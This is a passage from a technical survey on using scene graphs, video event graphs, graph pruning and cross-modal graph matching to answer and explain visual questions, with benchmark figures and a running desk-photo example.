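The 2026 comparison is cleaner because its exact graphs do not depend on human annotators. Pandey and colleagues raised accuracy with predicted graphs from 71.4% to 75.9% by using sharper images, a fixed list of object types, rules to correct common mistakes, and a better method of dividing the walk into rooms. The new method relied on the simulator's record of when the camera passed through a door, which a real robot would have to estimate. Exact graphs would still have added 7.5 points.

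The remaining errors are uneven. According to Garg and colleagues, who used the same graphs, the extractor found 96% of visible toilets but only 2% of drawers and shelves, and it listed a chair in about twice as many frames as contained one. The effect on answers depended on the question:

| Type of question | No graph | Predicted graph | Exact graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| When things were seen, or how many rooms | 54.8% | 84.9% | 93.1% |
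| What was where, or how many objects | 70.5% | 70.7% | 77.9% |

Predicted graphs added almost nothing on questions about what was where, which are the questions that a scene graph seems best suited to explain.

Better object detection did not always make the graph more useful for answering questions. Pandey and colleagues wrote a fixed set of rules that answers a question from the graph alone, or gives no answer if the evidence is missing. Correcting and removing unreliable object types raised the F-score for objects from 48.8% to 56.3% but lowered the share of questions that the rules answered correctly from 36.2% to 35.2%. Giving the most common answer to each type of question scored 49.4%, more than the rules achieved with any predicted graph.

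### What a true graph leaves out

Even an error-free scene graph omits most of what a photograph shows. The desk graph does not record the texture of the cups, the exact distance between a cup and the laptop, the depth of the scene or the woman's mood. It also lacks any object that nobody named, such as a cable behind the laptop. Extra attributes and edges could record some of this, but a label such as "close" still covers a range of distances.

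Zhang and Chao found that when a network was not given the image, adding an annotated graph of named objects and relations raised its accuracy on every type of question except "when". It scored 83.2% on "when" questions with or without the graph. They attribute this to the need for features of the whole image, which a list of objects does not supply.

Two photographs that differ only in the cup's position can share the desk graph described earlier, including (cup, on, desk) and (cup, left of, laptop), but require different answers to the question "Is the red cup about to fall off the desk?" In one, the cup stands in the middle of the desk's left side. In the other, it overhangs the edge. A network that receives only the graph and the question gets the same input for both photographs, so it can't reliably answer correctly for both. A vision-language model that also has the photograph could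 get both right, but its answers would then depend on pixels that the graph leaves out. The graph would still be true, but the third premise, that nothing outside it mattered, would be false.

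## Clip and event graphs from video

A scene graph describes a single moment. It can record that the woman at the desk is holding a phone, but not that she then puts it down and drinks from the red cup. A clip graph covers a stretch of video and adds links between moments, so it can support answers about order and change. It can also contain errors that a scene graph can't, such as events in the wrong order or one cup recorded as two at different moments.

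### Frames, events and hierarchies

Suppose that a ten-second video shows the same desk. The woman puts the phone down (0–4 seconds), lifts the red cup (4–7 seconds) and drinks from it (7–10 seconds). One way to represent the video is to build a scene graph for each of several frames and link them in order. With only some of the triples, this gives:

```
2 s   (woman, holding, phone)   (red cup, left of, laptop)
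        | before
5 s   (phone, on, desk)         (woman, holding, red cup)
        | before
8 s   (phone, on, desk)         (woman, drinking from, red cup)
```

*Graph Prompts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links each object to every object in the next frame's graph, with the label "before", and to every object in the previous frame's graph, with the label "after". Other systems link only the nodes that represent the same object. No triple in these frame graphs represents the woman putting the phone down, so a model has to infer that action from the change between (woman, holding, phone) and (phone, on, desk).

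An event graph records the actions themselves, with a start and end time for each node:

```
0–4 s    (woman, puts down, phone)
           | before
4–7 s    (woman, lifts, red cup)
           | before
7–10 s   (woman, drinks from, red cup)
```

Answering "What did the woman do after putting down the phone?" now takes only two nodes and one edge. But this graph no longer includes the laptop, so it doesn't contain the answer to the original question about the cup to the laptop's left. A related design, *Vgent* (2025), uses whole clips as nodes and finds the relevant ones by matching the question's keywords to the entities in each clip.

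A hierarchy keeps both levels by placing the frame graphs under clips, and the clips under the video:

```
video: the woman takes a drink at her desk
   clip 0–4 s: puts down the phone
      frame 2 s: (woman, holding, phone), (red cup, left of, laptop)
   clip 4–7 s: lifts the red cup
      frame 5 s: (woman, holding, red cup), (phone, on, desk)
   clip 7–10 s: drinks
      frame 8 s: (woman, drinking from, red cup), (phone, on, desk)
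```

*GHR-VQA* (2025) combines vectors from the frame graphs into clip vectors, then combines those into one video vector and uses it to predict the answer. The video vector mixes information from every frame, so it doesn't identify which part of the hierarchy affected the answer. For hours-long videos, *Bridging Modalities, Spanning Time* (2026) writes captions at four scales, from 30 seconds to an hour, and joins clips, entities and facts in one graph.

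In a test on 38 videos for *ENTER* (2025), annotators judged that 92% of event graphs contained enough information to answer a question about the video, compared with 21% of scene graphs. *ENTER* calls this sufficiency, but the test shows what a person could answer from the graph, not what a model's answer depended on.

The "before" edges are easy to over-interpret. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GraphThinker*, define the edges between events $e_i$ and $e_j$ by their times alone:

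$$\mathcal{E} = \{(e_i, e_j) \mid t_i^{\text{end}} \le t_j^{\text{start}}\}$$

The graph does not show why the woman put the phone down. A reader might conclude that she did it to drink, but the graph would be the same if her call had ended.

### From video to graph, step by step

Many systems build their graphs from captions rather than directly from frames. The pipeline of He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Video Large Language Models with Structured Multi-Video Collaborative Reasoning*, has five steps:

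1. A shot detector divides the video into scenes, and the program takes the middle frame of each scene as a keyframe.
2. A video language model writes a description of the whole video. The prompt requests as many details as possible, including colours, shapes and textures.
3. A language model parses the description into triples.
4. An image classifier checks whether the subject and object of each triple appear in the scene. If both do, the triple stays. If only one does, that object stays without the relation. If neither does, the program deletes the triple.
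5. The program assembles the graph. Each node's vector blends its name with visual features from the keyframe. Edges within a frame run from subject to object, and edges between frames link matching subjects and objects.

Any step can introduce an error. If the desk video is one continuous shot, the detector may return a single scene, whose keyframe shows the woman already holding the cup. If the captioning model then writes that she picks up the phone when she actually puts it down, the parser will extract the false triple (woman, picks up, phone). The filter won't catch this because it checks only objects, not relations, and both the woman and the phone are in the picture. The filter can also remove a true relation. If the phone has slid out of the keyframe, the filter removes it along with (woman, puts down, phone), which leaves the woman in the graph with no relations.

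The last step can turn a naming error into an identity error. If the captions use "cup" for both the red cup and the blue one, the links between frames may join the two. If a later caption uses "mug" for the red cup, it may become two objects. The vectors passed to the answering model correspond to subjects and objects, so it is unclear how much information about a relation such as "lifts" reaches the model.

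He and colleagues also retrieve similar videos and merge information from their graphs into the graph of the video in question. This can supply missing knowledge, such as what people usually do with a hollowed-out watermelon, but merging is a problem for an explanation because a triple from another video may be false of this one.

### Objects that leave and return

Suppose the camera turns to the woman's face while she drinks, then back to the desk. Most methods build each graph from the current view, so an object that leaves the view disappears from the graph along with all its relations, as *Towards Spatio-Temporal World Scene Graph Generation from Monocular Videos* (2026) points out. When the object returns, the program may treat it as new. *IDTCount* (2026) shows two recent systems treating a cup as new after an abrupt change of viewpoint, and counting a person twice after he leaves and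 re-enters the picture.

In the desk graph, this error would create a third cup, so the question "How many cups are there?" would get the wrong answer. The graph would also no longer connect the cup the woman drank from with the cup that had stood to the left of the laptop. Every triple could still be true of its own frame, so checking the frames one at a time would not reveal the mistake.

*CAM* (2026) tries to prevent such errors by passing descriptions of appearance from each clip to the next, though two identical cups would have the same description. *Cross-Visibility-Gap Identity Persistence for 4D Scene Graphs* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which an object reappears after someone has put it inside a moving container. Remembering which object went into which container raised re-identification accuracy from 58% to 100% on gaps longer than those in training. *Towards Spatio-Temporal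 World Scene Graph Generation* instead keeps a position in space for every object, visible or not, so the graph includes relations that a reader can't confirm from the current frame.

### How much the graph adds to the frames

Researchers can test whether a graph helps by giving the same model the video frames with and without it. He et al. did this on part of NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about causes and the order of events in short videos. Adding the video's own graph raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.8% to 83.6%, but a much smaller model improved only from 61.4% to 62.0%. The models were also trained to use the graphs, so some of the gain may come from the training.

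*GraphThinker* allows a more informative comparison because it also tests captions. Its vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, writes three sets of captions per video, with at most 5, 10 and 15 events. It converts the middle set into a draft graph with up to five triples per event, then revises the draft using the other two sets. Cheng and colleagues tested GraphThinker on ReXTime, where a model answers a question about cause and effect and gives the time span that supports its answer. In the table, "correct and well timed" means that the answer is right and the predicted and annotated spans overlap for at least half of the total time they cover.

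| Input | Accuracy, no extra training | Correct and well timed | Accuracy after training | Correct and well timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frames | 55.7% | 6.2% | 57.6% | 27.0% |
| frames and captions | 62.9% | 15.4% | 69.6% | 29.1% |
| frames and graph | 64.2% | 18.0% | 72.2% | 32.0% |

Without extra training, the graph added 8.5 points of accuracy, but captions alone added 7.2. The quality of the text mattered more than whether it was a caption or a graph. When a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote both for the same answering model, accuracy rose to 71.6% with captions and 72.6% with graphs. On a second benchmark, VidHalluc, the graph added about 8 points for event order and for scene changes, but only 0.5 points for yes-or-no questions about actions.

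The revision step follows common-sense rules. It deletes actions that can't happen together, such as sitting and running, and actions that lack a necessary earlier step. It also carries a state such as "holding a bag" into the next event unless a caption mentions that it ended. For this step, the model receives the draft and captions but not the video. If the captions never mentioned that the woman put down her phone, the revised graph would keep it in her hand while she drank. If they left out that she lifted the cup, the revision could delete the drinking. The rules make a graph more coherent, and so perhaps more plausible to a reader, but they add no evidence that it is true.

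Cheng and colleagues checked 50 of the graphs against their videos. They call this an audit of faithfulness, but it measures groundedness. They judged the triples correct in 72% of the graphs, partly correct in 16% and seriously wrong in 12%. The division into events was correct in 76%.

Adding a graph can also lower accuracy. *Bridging Vision Language Models and Symbolic Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Ma, Pathak and Wang, 2025) describes SG-VLM, a system that makes graphs of 16 frames per video. A vision-language model names the objects and their interactions, while a detector and depth estimates supply spatial relations such as "behind". The system then looks for each main action over several frames. The answering model receives the frames and some or all of the graphs.

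Across four models and three benchmarks, the model without a graph did best in ten of the twelve comparisons. On NExT-QA, for example, the strongest model scored 86.0% with frames alone and 83.1% with all the graphs added. The results for one of the weaker models on the same benchmark show where graphs helped:

| Question type | No graph | All graphs | Graphs of relevant frames | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
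| what happens next | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| what happens at the same time | 77.2% | 76.2% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| how many | 67.8% | 63.8% | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| where | 93.5% | 89.8% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| why | 78.6% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| how | 79.2% | 78.6% | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| all types, including others | 78.4% | 75.9% | 76.8% | 77.7% |

Every version with a graph did worse than the same model without one on both types of causal question ("why" and "how"), although Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that graphs improve causal reasoning. On NExT-QA, all four models did better with only the graph's objects than with the full graph, which suggests that many of the relations were wrong or distracting. But the objects alone explain less, because they don't show who did what to whom.

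More accurate graphs might change these results. *Towards Fine-Grained Video Question Answering* (Dai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides human-annotated graphs of video frames that could be used to test this. But the researchers generated their questions from the graphs, so the graphs have the same built-in advantage as those in GQA. Their model, SGVLM, is unrelated to SG-VLM.

VideoGraph, the system in *Because Flat Retrieval Is Not Enough*, combines transcript segments, clips, topics and entities in one graph per video. It scored 77.6% on NExT-QA, ahead of the earlier systems in the comparison, with its largest gains on questions about time and causes. Those systems used different answering models and preprocessing, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the graph improves on frames alone. The paper cautions that the results don't prove that the graph caused the gains.

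### Long video and the cost of compression

The case for a graph is strongest when the video is too long for the model to take in. *Graph it first! Enabling Reasoning on Long-form Egocentric Videos through Scene Graphs* (Taluzzi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2026) used first-person kitchen recordings, averaging 44.6 minutes of video per question. At one frame per second, that is nearly 2,700 frames, but InternVL3, one of the paper's models, accepted at most 32, or about one every 84 seconds. All three events at the desk could fall between two such frames.

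Graphs need far fewer tokens, the units in which a model receives text and images, than video frames do. In He and colleagues' tests, a graph added about 800 tokens to an input of 13,000 that included 64 frames. The computation a model uses for attention grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so cutting the tokens to a tenth cuts that computation to about a hundredth. A program can also reuse the graph for every question about the same video.

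Taluzzi and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a graph for each minute of video. Each graph lists fixed parts of the kitchen, movable objects with their initial positions, and timed events such as picking up a mug from a cabinet. For each new minute, the model also receives the list of objects found so far and adds only new ones. The answering model then gets the graph instead of the video, plus any images that the question refers to. With Gemini also answering, accuracy on five-option questions was:

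| Question type | Frames | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| recipes and their steps | 51.8% | 61.5% |
| ingredients | 34.0% | 37.3% |
| positions of objects | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| movements of objects | 26.7% | 32.7% |
| details of short actions | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| average of these | 39.5% | 42.7% |
| nutrition | 32.7% | 24.7% |
| what the person is looking at | 34.0% | 29.0% |
| average of all seven | 37.7% | 38.2% |

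The main result leaves out the last two types of question because they don't inherently require reasoning over long periods. Including them reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 0.4. Of the eight models, six did better with the graph on the five main types, and two of the smallest did worse. Using ordinary captions from Gemini gave a score of 39.5% on those types, no better than using the frames, so the graph's structure may have helped more here than it did in *GraphThinker*.

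A graph written before the question is known has to omit details that may be needed to answer it. The prompt allowed at most 15 events per minute. In one failure, the graph left out the number on a kitchen scale. In another, it recorded that someone dried their hands but not where they held them. Accuracy fell with more compression, from 42.7% when each graph covered one minute to 31.7% when each covered five.

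Errors also last longer in this format because the graph lists only each object's initial position, so a model has to work out later positions from the events. If the graph of the desk video missed the event in which the woman puts the phone down, the phone would still appear to be in her hand at the end. Taluzzi and colleagues inspected 17 minutes of video by hand and found that 15.5% of the 322 recorded actions were false, such as picking up a bottle that the person had put down. Another 9.9% were incomplete, 8.1% involved the wrong object and 3.1% had the wrong time. If no action had more than one of these faults, 37% of the actions were faulty. An explanation made of three such actions would have about a 25% chance of containing no errors, assuming errors are independent.

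Some systems avoid part of this loss by returning to the video. *FocusGraph* (2026) uses graphs to choose the relevant clips, then gives the answering model original frames from those clips, so the model can read the number on the scale. But the graph explains only why the system chose those clips, and the answer may depend on anything visible in them.

### Aids to accuracy or explanations?

Cheng, Ma and Taluzzi describe their graphs as interpretable, but they mainly tested whether the graphs improved accuracy. None of them changed a triple to see whether the answer changed. Because Taluzzi's graph replaces the video, an answer can't depend on visual details missing from the graph (apart from any images in the question), but it could depend on any of the events the graph lists.

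*GraphThinker* has a further difficulty, because its training discourages reliance on the graph. If $A_{\text{video}}$ and $A_{\text{graph}}$ are the amounts of attention that the answer gives to the video and to the graph, the model earns a larger reward for a larger value of

$$\frac{A_{\text{video}}}{A_{\text{video}} + A_{\text{graph}}}$$

provided that its answer and timing are already reasonable. This raised the share of attention on the video from 42% to 52%. It probably protects the answer from errors in the graph, but it also makes the graph a less complete account of the answer. The same concern applies to Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-to-Frame RAG*, who draw the relevant subgraph as an extra frame at the end of the video and call the method auditable. A reader can inspect what the model received, but not whether the answer came from the drawing or from the rest of the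 video.

Two experiments changed the graph. In one, Pandey and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL frames from real videos of rooms and asked it 2,362 questions. It scored 47.3% with frames alone, 44.0% with the correct graph added, and 43.8% with the graph of a different scene. Individual answers may have changed, but overall accuracy was almost the same with the correct graph as with the wrong one.

In *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026), a model judges videos using both the video and its scene graph. The researchers tested what happened when they corrupted the graphs. Among judgements that stayed the same, the share citing the graph fell from 46% with intact graphs to 23% with moderate corruption and 17% with heavier corruption, as the model turned to the video instead. This shift is a useful safeguard against bad graphs, but it also means that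 a judgement can cite a graph and still remain the same when that graph is damaged.

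## Pruning a graph to fit the question

A full scene graph contains far more than most questions need. The desk question needs two of six nodes. The GQA graphs used by He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, have 19 nodes and 68 edges on average. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that seem irrelevant to a question before the answering model receives the graph. It shortens the input and may remove distractions, and the part that remains often serves as the explanation. (Other methods select a subgraph inside the answering network, or after it has answered.)

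Pruning a true scene graph leaves it true, but can remove something that the answer needs.

### Four rules for choosing what to keep

The simplest rule scores each node by its similarity to the question. A language model converts the question and the node's text, such as "cup, red", into vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, the same formula that Xiao and colleagues used to match relations. The program keeps the nodes that score above a cut-off and any edges between them. This rule scores each node separately, so it doesn't account for whether one object is needed to identify another. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026), which is about pruning image tokens, warns that GQA answers may depend on several objects or on a relation, so keeping only the most prominent object may not be enough.

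An early remedy was to add a score for distance within the graph. In *Open-Set Knowledge-Based Visual Question Answering with Inference Paths*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) built graphs of 1,000 nodes from the words of the question, the objects in the image and related entries in ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge. A breadth-first search starts from the nodes that came from the question or image and works outwards one edge at a time, which gives each node a score $s_{\text{bfs}}$ for its distance from them. The program then keeps the 100 nodes with the highest values of

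$$s_{\text{prune}} = 0.3\,s_{\text{bfs}} + 0.7\,s_{\text{cos}}$$

where $s_{\text{cos}}$ is a cosine score that also takes the image into account. This leaves few isolated nodes but doesn't guarantee a connected graph. It can also remove the answer, because the answers in this system are themselves nodes. The 1,000-node graphs contained enough correct answers for a maximum score of 68.8%, and the 100 remaining nodes for 63.1%.

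G-Retriever guarantees a connected result by treating pruning as a prize-collecting Steiner tree problem. The $k$ nodes most similar to the question receive prizes from $k$ down to 1, and so do the $k$ most similar edges. All other nodes and edges have a prize of zero, and every edge costs $C$. The program looks for the connected subgraph $S$, with nodes $V_S$ and edges $E_S$, that has the highest value of

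$$\sum_{n \in V_S}\text{prize}(n) + \sum_{e \in E_S}\text{prize}(e) - C\,|E_S|$$

So a node without a prize can stay if it connects nodes or edges whose prizes outweigh the cost. For scene graphs, He and colleagues set $k = 3$ and $C = 1$. *UniRel* (2025) points out that the time needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of nodes to connect. G-Retriever therefore uses a fast approximation, which may miss the best subgraph.

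A language model can also choose directly which parts of the graph to keep. *KG-ViP* (Li, Ke and colleagues, 2026) first uses the question to retrieve facts from a commonsense graph. A vision-language model then receives these facts with the scene graph and returns lists of the entities and relations to keep. The prompt for this step doesn't include the question, so the model keeps objects that are relevant to the retrieved facts, which can include objects the question doesn't name. For the question "What could the woman use to call for help?", a fact such as (phone, used for, calling) would support keeping the phone.

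### The desk graph under two rules

The made-up scores below show how a cut-off and a Steiner tree can give different results for the question "What colour is the cup to the left of the laptop?" The cut-off is 0.5 and applies to nodes. The tree uses $k = 2$, because the graph is small, and $C = 1$.

| Node or edge | Made-up score | Above the cut-off? | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cup | 0.71 | yes | 2 |
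| blue cup | 0.69 | yes | 1 |
| laptop | 0.48 | no | 0 |
| desk | 0.35 | no | 0 |
| phone | 0.22 | no | 0 |
| woman | 0.15 | no | 0 |
| red cup, left of, laptop | 0.66 | – | 2 |
| blue cup, right of, laptop | 0.61 | – | 1 |
| the other four edges | 0.20 or less | – | 0 |

The cut-off keeps only the two cups. No edge joins them directly, so the pruned graph has no edges. A model that received only this graph would have to guess between "red" and "blue". A cut-off of 0.45 would have kept the laptop, but the best cut-off may differ between questions.

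The tree compares connected subgraphs, including these:

| Subgraph | Node prizes | Edge prizes | Edge costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cup | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| red cup, laptop | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| red cup, laptop, blue cup | 3 | 3 | 2 | **4** |
| red cup, desk, blue cup | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| red cup, laptop, blue cup, desk | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best subgraph joins both cups to the laptop. The laptop has no prize, but it stays because both of the edges with prizes end there. Without edge prizes, it would be dropped, because joining the cups through it would give a total of 1, less than the 2 for the red cup alone. Joining them through the desk would also give 1, so the node prizes alone don't identify the right connection. A rule that scored whole triples might also have kept the laptop, since (red cup, left of, laptop) closely matches the question.

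The tree also keeps the blue cup, which the explanation doesn't need. With these prizes, no edge cost $C$ makes the red cup and laptop the single best choice. If $C$ is below 2, adding the blue cup raises the total. If $C$ is above 2, the red cup alone does better. At exactly 2, all three options tie.

### Effects on accuracy and size

G-Retriever's pruning reduced the average GQA graph from 19 nodes to 5, and its text from 1,396 tokens to 235. G-Retriever tested the effect of pruning on accuracy only with WebQSP, a set of questions about a large knowledge graph. Accuracy was 70.5% with pruning and 63.8% without. But the paper's settings limited the text to 512 tokens, and an unpruned WebQSP graph takes about 100,000, so the comparison was probably between a pruned graph and an arbitrary fragment of the full one.

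KG-ViP provides a test on scene graphs. A separate language model scored the answers, shown here out of 100:

| Pruning of the scene graph | FVQA 2.0+ | MVQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| guided by the question | 59.8 | 33.4 |
| guided by commonsense facts | 60.4 | 35.4 |

Pruning made almost no difference on FVQA 2.0+, where most questions need one outside fact. It added 4.4 points on MVQA, whose questions about films need several steps. Some of this gain may have come from better facts rather than a smaller graph, because the objects left after pruning determine which further facts the system retrieves. Li and colleagues don't report how much smaller the graphs became.

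Results from other kinds of graph suggest that pruning helps only when it keeps the necessary objects. In *Event-Grounding Graph* (2025), which uses a robot's observations, pruning shortened the graph by about 65%, cut token use by 36% and gave better results than the complete graph. *Token-Budgeted Candidate Retrieval for 3D Scene-Grounded VLMs* (2026) compared several methods of selecting which objects to keep, using 300 descriptions of objects in 3D scenes. The model located the described object in 67.0% of cases with the full graph and 67.3% with a trained selector, which kept that object 96% of the time. With a nearest-neighbour method that kept it 57% of the time, accuracy fell to 41.0%, slightly below the 44.3% for random selection.

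### Writing a small graph from the start

Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, have a vision-language model write a small graph for each question, so there is no full graph to prune. During training the model answers twice, first with the image and then with only the question and its own graph. If the second answer is correct, the model earns a sufficiency reward of 1 and a minimality reward of

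$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda L}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the graph relative to the average in the initial training data, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first 30% of training. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, a graph of average length earns a minimality reward of 1/2, and a graph half as long earns 2/3. A wrong answer earns neither reward.

The table gives results for the full training method on MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. In the caption version, the model wrote a short caption instead of a graph and answered from that caption.

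| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, graph only | Caption only | Graph and image | Graph length, tokens | Caption length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL | 38.7% | 37.9% | 40.1% | 106 | 120 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL | 39.1% | 39.4% | 41.7% | 102 | 116 |
| MathVerse, Qwen2.5-VL | 54.2% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 106 | 140 |
| MathVerse, Qwen3-VL | 53.7% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 100 | 123 |

Across all their training settings on these benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that graphs were about 16% shorter than captions, with similar accuracy. Removing the image lowered scores by at most 2.6 points in the table. But they didn't compare the small graphs with full ones or train a version without the minimality reward, so the results don't show what minimality contributed. The graphs were only partly specific to the question. On a third benchmark, MME, graphs that the two models in the table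 wrote for two different questions about the same image shared 27% and 29% of their triples. Before reinforcement learning the figures were 28% and 29%, so the length penalty seems to have had little effect on this overlap.

These rewards also have a loophole. The model sees the image and the question when it writes the graph, so it can work out the answer first and put it in the graph. For the desk question, the single triple (answer, is, red) would earn a high reward because it is short and leads to the right answer, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the laptop or the cup's position.

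Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering*. Similarity scores can miss the answer, they argue, and the nodes that connect the others add noise, so they train a language model to choose nodes from G-Retriever's tree. The training examples list the correct answers first and give them the most weight. This raised accuracy on WebQSP to 77.0%, from 73.8% for a fine-tuned G-Retriever. But the model that prunes the graph is then already working out much of the answer, and the pruned graph doesn't show how the model chose the nodes.

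Jin and colleagues' model can also list nodes that were not in the graph it received, and the system passes these on to the answering model. They tested this on text-based graphs. A system that did the same with the desk graph might add a computer mouse that isn't in the photograph, because laptops often have one nearby. The pruned graph would then describe the photograph incorrectly, even if the full graph had been correct.

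### What pruning does to an explanation

G-Retriever's answering model receives no image, so if pruning removes the woman from the desk graph, she can't affect that model's computation. This helps to satisfy the third premise, that nothing outside the displayed part mattered, although the model can still use the wording of the question and what it learned in training.

Removed nodes can still affect the answer by changing what else the program keeps. Suppose the phone had scored higher than the blue cup. It would have received the second node prize, and the tree's total would have been 3 with or without the blue cup. The phone would not be in the tree, because no chain of edges connects it to the cups, but it could still have determined whether the answering model received the blue cup.

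The explanation must also show what the answer depended on within the remaining graph. G-Retriever supplies the pruned graph both as text and as a single vector from a graph neural network. He and colleagues concluded that the two were complementary. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the GQA graphs. Removing the text reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 30.2%, while replacing the vector with one from a different graph reduced it by only 1.1 points. A version trained with the same vector for every graph also scored 81.4%. The answers therefore depended heavily on the text and hardly at all on the vector. This is good evidence that the pruned graph mattered, but it doesn't identify which of its triples did.

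The case for the third premise is weaker when the model also has the image. KG-ViP gives its answering model both the original image and the pruned graph, so a blue cup pruned from the graph could still affect the answer.

In either case, a reader who sees only the pruned graph can't tell what is missing. If a second cup, labelled "mug", stood to the left of the laptop, a low score could remove it, and the remaining graph would still seem to give a clear reason for "red". Questions about number and absence are particularly difficult. If a photograph contains five cups but only three nodes can receive prizes, the pruned graph may show three cups, and a reader can't tell whether there were more.

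Highlighting the retained part of the full graph would show what the program removed, but not why. A similarity score doesn't explain the choice, and a node in a Steiner tree may be included only to connect two others. KG-ViP prompts a model to list the entities and relations to keep, but not to give reasons for keeping them or leaving out the rest.

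## Matching graphs across text, image and video

Pruning can keep both cups and the laptop without recording which cup the question refers to. Alignment adds this link by matching nodes or edges in one medium's graph to those in another's. If the model uses the match to produce its answer, the alignment can show why it reported the colour of one cup and not the other. In many systems, however, the alignment shown to the reader plays little or no part in producing the answer.

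### Hard and soft matching

The desk question gives a graph with two nodes, cup and laptop, and the edge "left of". Suppose that a model compares these nodes with four nodes of the desk graph and gets these made-up similarities:

| Question node | red cup | blue cup | laptop | desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| laptop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Hard matching gives each question node one image node. "Laptop" goes to the laptop, but "cup" fits both cups equally well, so the program has to choose arbitrarily. Soft matching gives each question node a spread of weights over all the image nodes. A common formula is the softmax, which makes each weight proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the similarity and a larger $\tau$ spreads the weights more evenly. With $\tau = 0.2$, the weights are:

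| Question node | red cup | blue cup | laptop | desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 48.5% | 48.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| laptop | 1.7% | 1.7% | 92.0% | 4.6% |

The model then usually mixes the image nodes' vectors in these proportions, so its vector for "cup" is about half red cup and half blue cup. If the model answers "red", these weights don't explain why.

The relation can break the tie. Let each matched pair cost 1 minus its similarity, and add 1 if the image graph has no "left of" edge from the first matched node to the second:

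| Match for "cup" | Match for "laptop" | Node costs | Broken relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cup | laptop | 0.3 | 0 | **0.3** |
| blue cup | laptop | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| red cup | desk | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

The calculation now chooses the red cup, and would still do so if the blue cup had a perfect similarity of 1 to the word "cup". But an error in the image graph can make the choice wrong. If the graph had the two cups' positions swapped, the same calculation would choose the blue one.

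### Optimal transport and Gromov-Wasserstein

Optimal transport treats soft matching as moving weight from one set of nodes to another at the lowest total cost. Let $u_i$ be the weight of question node $i$ and $v_j$ the weight of image node $j$, with each set of weights adding up to 1. If $c_{ij}$ is the cost of matching the two nodes and $T_{ij}$ the amount of weight moved between them, the problem is

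$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,c_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = u_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = v_j$$

The matrix $T$ is the transport plan. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Optimal Transport for Cross-Domain Alignment*, point out that node costs alone can't identify the right book in a picture of several books and desks. Gromov-Wasserstein matching therefore compares pairs of nodes. If $C_{ii'}$ is the distance between two question nodes and $C'_{jj'}$ the distance between two image nodes, it minimises

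$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,\left|C_{ii'} - C'_{jj'}\right|$$

under the same constraints. The cost rises when nodes that are close together in one graph match nodes that are far apart in the other. On its own, this ignores what the nodes are. The words "boy" and "girl" are about as similar to each other as "football" and "basketball", so it could match one pair with the other. *Fused* Gromov-Wasserstein matching combines the two costs. In its simplest form, the definition in *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) is

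$$\min_T\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,c_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{i,i',j,j'} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,\left|C_{ii'} - C'_{jj'}\right|$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of the pairs.

These distances don't include relation names such as "left of". Graph Optimal Transport computes them from the cosine similarity between two nodes' vectors, which is the same in both directions. If the two cups are equally far from the laptop, swapping them leaves the Gromov-Wasserstein cost unchanged. This cost can't replace the "left of" check in the worked example unless the vectors already contain the cups' positions.

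Ji, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Complex-query Referring Image Segmentation*, use another kind of structure to find the object that a long description refers to. They match the description's dependency graph to the image's scene graph, partly by counting the edges that enter and leave each node and its neighbours. These counts alone can't distinguish the two cups in the desk graph, because they are identical for both. Still, adding structure to visual and text features raised the average overlap with the correct region from 16.4% to 24.4%, while structure alone gave 15.0%. The test may have favoured this method, because ChatGPT wrote the descriptions from relations extracted by the same type of scene-graph generator that the method uses.

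The gains in question answering were smaller. On VQA 2.0, a standard set of questions about photographs, adding Graph Optimal Transport to an existing network raised accuracy from 66.00% to 66.44%. Node costs alone gave 66.26%, and pair costs alone gave 66.21%. The transport cost was only an extra training objective. Chen and colleagues call the transport plan more interpretable than ordinary attention weights. It does show a matching more clearly, but the network didn't use that matching to compute its answer.

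The constraints also cause a problem by requiring every image node to receive its full share of weight. If all six nodes in the desk graph have equal shares, half of the question's weight must go to the desk, the woman and the phone. *VTaMo* (2026), a system for translating sign language, avoids this by adding an empty "null" token that irrelevant frames can match.

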